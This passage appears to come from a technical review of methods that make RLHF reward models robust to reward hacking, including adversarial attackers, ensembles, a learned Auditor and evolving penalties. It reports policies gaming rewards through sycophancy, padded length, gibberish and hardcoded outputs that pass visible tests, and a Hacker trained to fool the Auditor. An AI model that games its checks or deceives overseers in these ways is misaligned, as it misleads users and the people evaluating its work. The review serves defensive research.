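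The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting policy's answers to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The attacker therefore has to write an answer that the target scores above average and the second model scores as low as possible. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. Weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, because two models can give an answer different scores even when both scores are high.

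The attacks worked on large reward models. Human judges confirmed that the overrated answer was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B overrated answers without punctuation.

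To retrain the target, Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as better. No person checks these labels, but they are plausible because disagreement predicted low quality among the attacker's answers, where its correlation with gold reward was −0.70. The correlation was only −0.05 among the starting policy's answers, so penalizing disagreement throughout training would mostly add noise.

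About 1,000 such pairs gave the best results, and adding more made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker no longer succeeded.

With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold model, peak gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that gold reward declined later and by less. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it was a poor indicator of these improvements.

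*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. A language model judge preferred policies trained against adversarially trained reward models to policies trained against the ordinary one. Those policies also had a lower KL divergence per token, so some of their advantage may come from weaker optimization pressure.

### Errors that the attacker avoids

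The classifier can still have flaws even if the attack stops working after two rounds. Suppose an apology adds one point to the score in both reward models. With $\lambda=10$, apologizing changes the attacker's reward by $1-10=-9$, so the attacker learns not to apologize. Adv-RM therefore steers away from any spurious feature that both models reward, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss answers that all the models overrate. Its attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, which suggests that they mostly exploited quirks specific to one model.

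Causal debiasing has nearly the opposite coverage, since it targets the shared errors and does little about one model's quirks.

A search can find errors that reward models share if something other than a second reward model establishes that an answer is bad. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones, and the reward model learns to detect them. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary reads the scoring rubric and writes a deliberately useless answer. If that answer scores well, it is an exploit, even if other judges would also score it well.

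### Why ensembles fail together

Combining several reward models is an older defence that needs no search. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Neither rule led to overoptimization with best-of-n up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats), even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under PPO, both rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent it, but a single reward model needed one twenty times as large, which lowered its policy's performance.

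Taking an ensemble's lowest score blocks an exploit only if at least one member does not overrate the answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found cases where every member probably does. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked best. In best-of-n summarization, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

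Even so, a policy trained against the best kind of ensemble doubled the length of its summaries. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. A developer looking for features that predict the labels would not have flagged lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so they agree where their errors are largest. Only three of the five members led to a similar rise in lists when used alone, though, so a more cautious rule than averaging might have helped.

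Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem mathematically. Let the error of member $j$ be $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ members and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of one another, with equal variance. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j).$$

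Adding members reduces only the second part of the average's error. Disagreement does not depend on $c$, so it cannot be used to detect a shared bias. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be identified from the members' scores alone, because raising every answer's true quality by some amount and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Identifying it requires outside evidence of quality.

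If the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the ensemble is worth

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. Four real judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to $\rho\approx0.56$. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors relative to another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all the others share.

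In a test on school mathematics problems, choosing among 32 candidate answers by the average score of five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than using a single judge typically did. None of the more elaborate rules, including taking the lowest score, reliably beat the average. The policy solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could detect only large differences between the rules.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that save computation by attaching several output layers to one shared backbone. However, they lack the separate pretraining that made ensembles most useful in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

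### A detector inside the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a detector for exploits. Their method has two stages. In the first, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model, while a small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal vector for each answer and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

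$$R(x,y)+\lambda\log A(x,y),$$

minus a KL penalty, so it also gains by fooling the Auditor. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest answers and from a store of older ones that it had failed to detect.

The Auditor's examples of genuine answers are preferred answers from the original data. For examples of exploits, Beigi and colleagues choose Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction. They compare the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker answer, in the reward model's internal space, with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

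In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward

$$R_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma=2$ for sycophancy and length and $\gamma=3$ for code. The Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, answers with these probabilities keep about 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

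The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is how often the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming means passing visible tests through tricks such as hardcoded outputs. The last column is the share of programs that pass hidden tests.

| Method | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
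| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Among the policies trained with reinforcement learning, the Auditor's did best on every measure, but the starting policy was still less sycophantic, gave shorter responses and was less prone to gaming. On the hidden tests, which measure true reward without a judge, the Auditor's policy beat ordinary PPO by only 1.3 points.

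The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, because both methods use the Hacker's answers. The Auditor's advantage may come from training through many rounds against a Hacker that kept adapting, while the reward model was retrained just once. This is likelier than Beigi and colleagues' explanation, which is that retraining is a one-time fix the policy can get around, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. They freeze the Auditor before the second stage, so it is a one-time fix as well.

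The Auditor may also have learned to recognize the Hacker's writing style, since its genuine examples come from the preference data and its exploit examples come from the Hacker. The gain on hidden tests suggests that it learned more than style.

### Transfer between exploits

Training the Hacker on one kind of exploit also increased another. Training it only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised its code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

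Protection transferred well between sycophancy and length, but less well from sycophancy to code gaming. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 reached by one trained on length. An Auditor trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, compared with 38.4% for one trained on sycophancy. The sycophancy Auditor reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

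A detector can thus suppress exploits that its developers did not target, if those exploits resemble the ones it trained on. It would probably not suppress a bias that the annotators share. If annotators preferred apologetic answers, for example, the Auditor's genuine examples would include those answers. Beigi and colleagues note that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

### New exploits after retraining

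*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the health company Sword Health that directly tested whether exploitation returns after a correction. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay".

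The researchers had a list of 20 exploits from an earlier run. They built about 15,000 pairs in which an answer with none of these exploits beats an answer with at least one, added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test data stayed almost the same (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When they trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The exploits in this run were mostly different from the first 20.

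This is close to bias substitution, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Baldo and colleagues required the preferred answer in each new pair to score highly under the old reward model, which could have taught the new model the old one's remaining biases. Two runs against the same reward model might also produce different exploits by chance. A run with the original reward model and longer conversations produced exploits that partly overlapped with those from the first run, which is some evidence against chance as the explanation.

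The researchers' own method, Dynalize, corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at about 3.84. In creative writing, the benchmark score ended at 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without them. Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

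Dynalize can act only after an exploit has begun to spread. Until a penalty targeted them, openings with "Okay" spread as fast as they did without penalties. The approach also depends on describing the exploit correctly in words. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) followed 100 rounds of patching in five simulated environments and found that loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches addressed how an exploit looked but not its mechanism, so later outputs often used the same exploit in a form that complied better with the patch's wording.

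### Combining the two approaches

Repeated search and causal debiasing could complement each other because they reduce different errors. In Afrin and Shihab's notation, suppose the shared error and each member's own error both have variance 1. A single classifier then has an error variance of 2, and the average of five has 1.2. If debiasing removes half of the shared variance, these fall to 1.5 and 0.7 respectively.

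Bukharin and colleagues call Adv-RM complementary to RRM's data augmentation, but they tested the two only separately. RRM was a strong competitor in their experiments, though its training was less stable.

Search could also supply the feature names that causal debiasing needs. In Baldo and colleagues' new pairs, the two answers differ in many ways besides the exploit, so the retrained model could have learned from any of those differences. Pairs in which an editor adds or removes only the exploit, as in CROME, would isolate it better. The adjustment by Song and colleagues already does part of this, because it starts from examples of exploitation and looks for the internal features behind them.

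### Labels, compute and knowledge of the bias

The methods differ most in what developers have to supply. The figures come from experiments of very different sizes, so they indicate what kind of input each method needs but not how much.

| Method | New labels | Extra compute | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection or calibration | Few or none | Very little | The spurious feature |
| CROME | Edits and labels from a language model | Rewriting the data and retraining once | None of the spurious features, but an oracle that knows what makes answers good |
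| Repeated rounds | 1,000 comparisons per round | A new classifier and policy per round | None in advance |
| Ensemble of five | None | Training and running five classifiers | None |
| Adv-RM, two rounds | None from people | 672 GPU-hours instead of 224 | None |
| Auditor | Checks that the genuine examples are good | About 72 hours on eight GPUs | The kind of task where exploits occur |
| Dynalize | None from people | A language model's check of every answer | None in advance, but each exploit must be describable |

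Adv-RM takes three times as much compute as ordinary training because each of its two rounds requires training another attacker and another reward model. Correcting a known bias by projection takes far less, not counting the work of finding the bias, which may require an optimized policy.

The methods that need no human labels rely instead on an automatic sign that an answer is bad, such as disagreement between models or a language model's evaluation. For a safety classifier, these signs are least reliable when every model involved rates a harmful answer as safe. Expert labels on the policy's own answers are the most direct way to catch such cases, and repeated rounds apply those labels to the answers where they are most useful.
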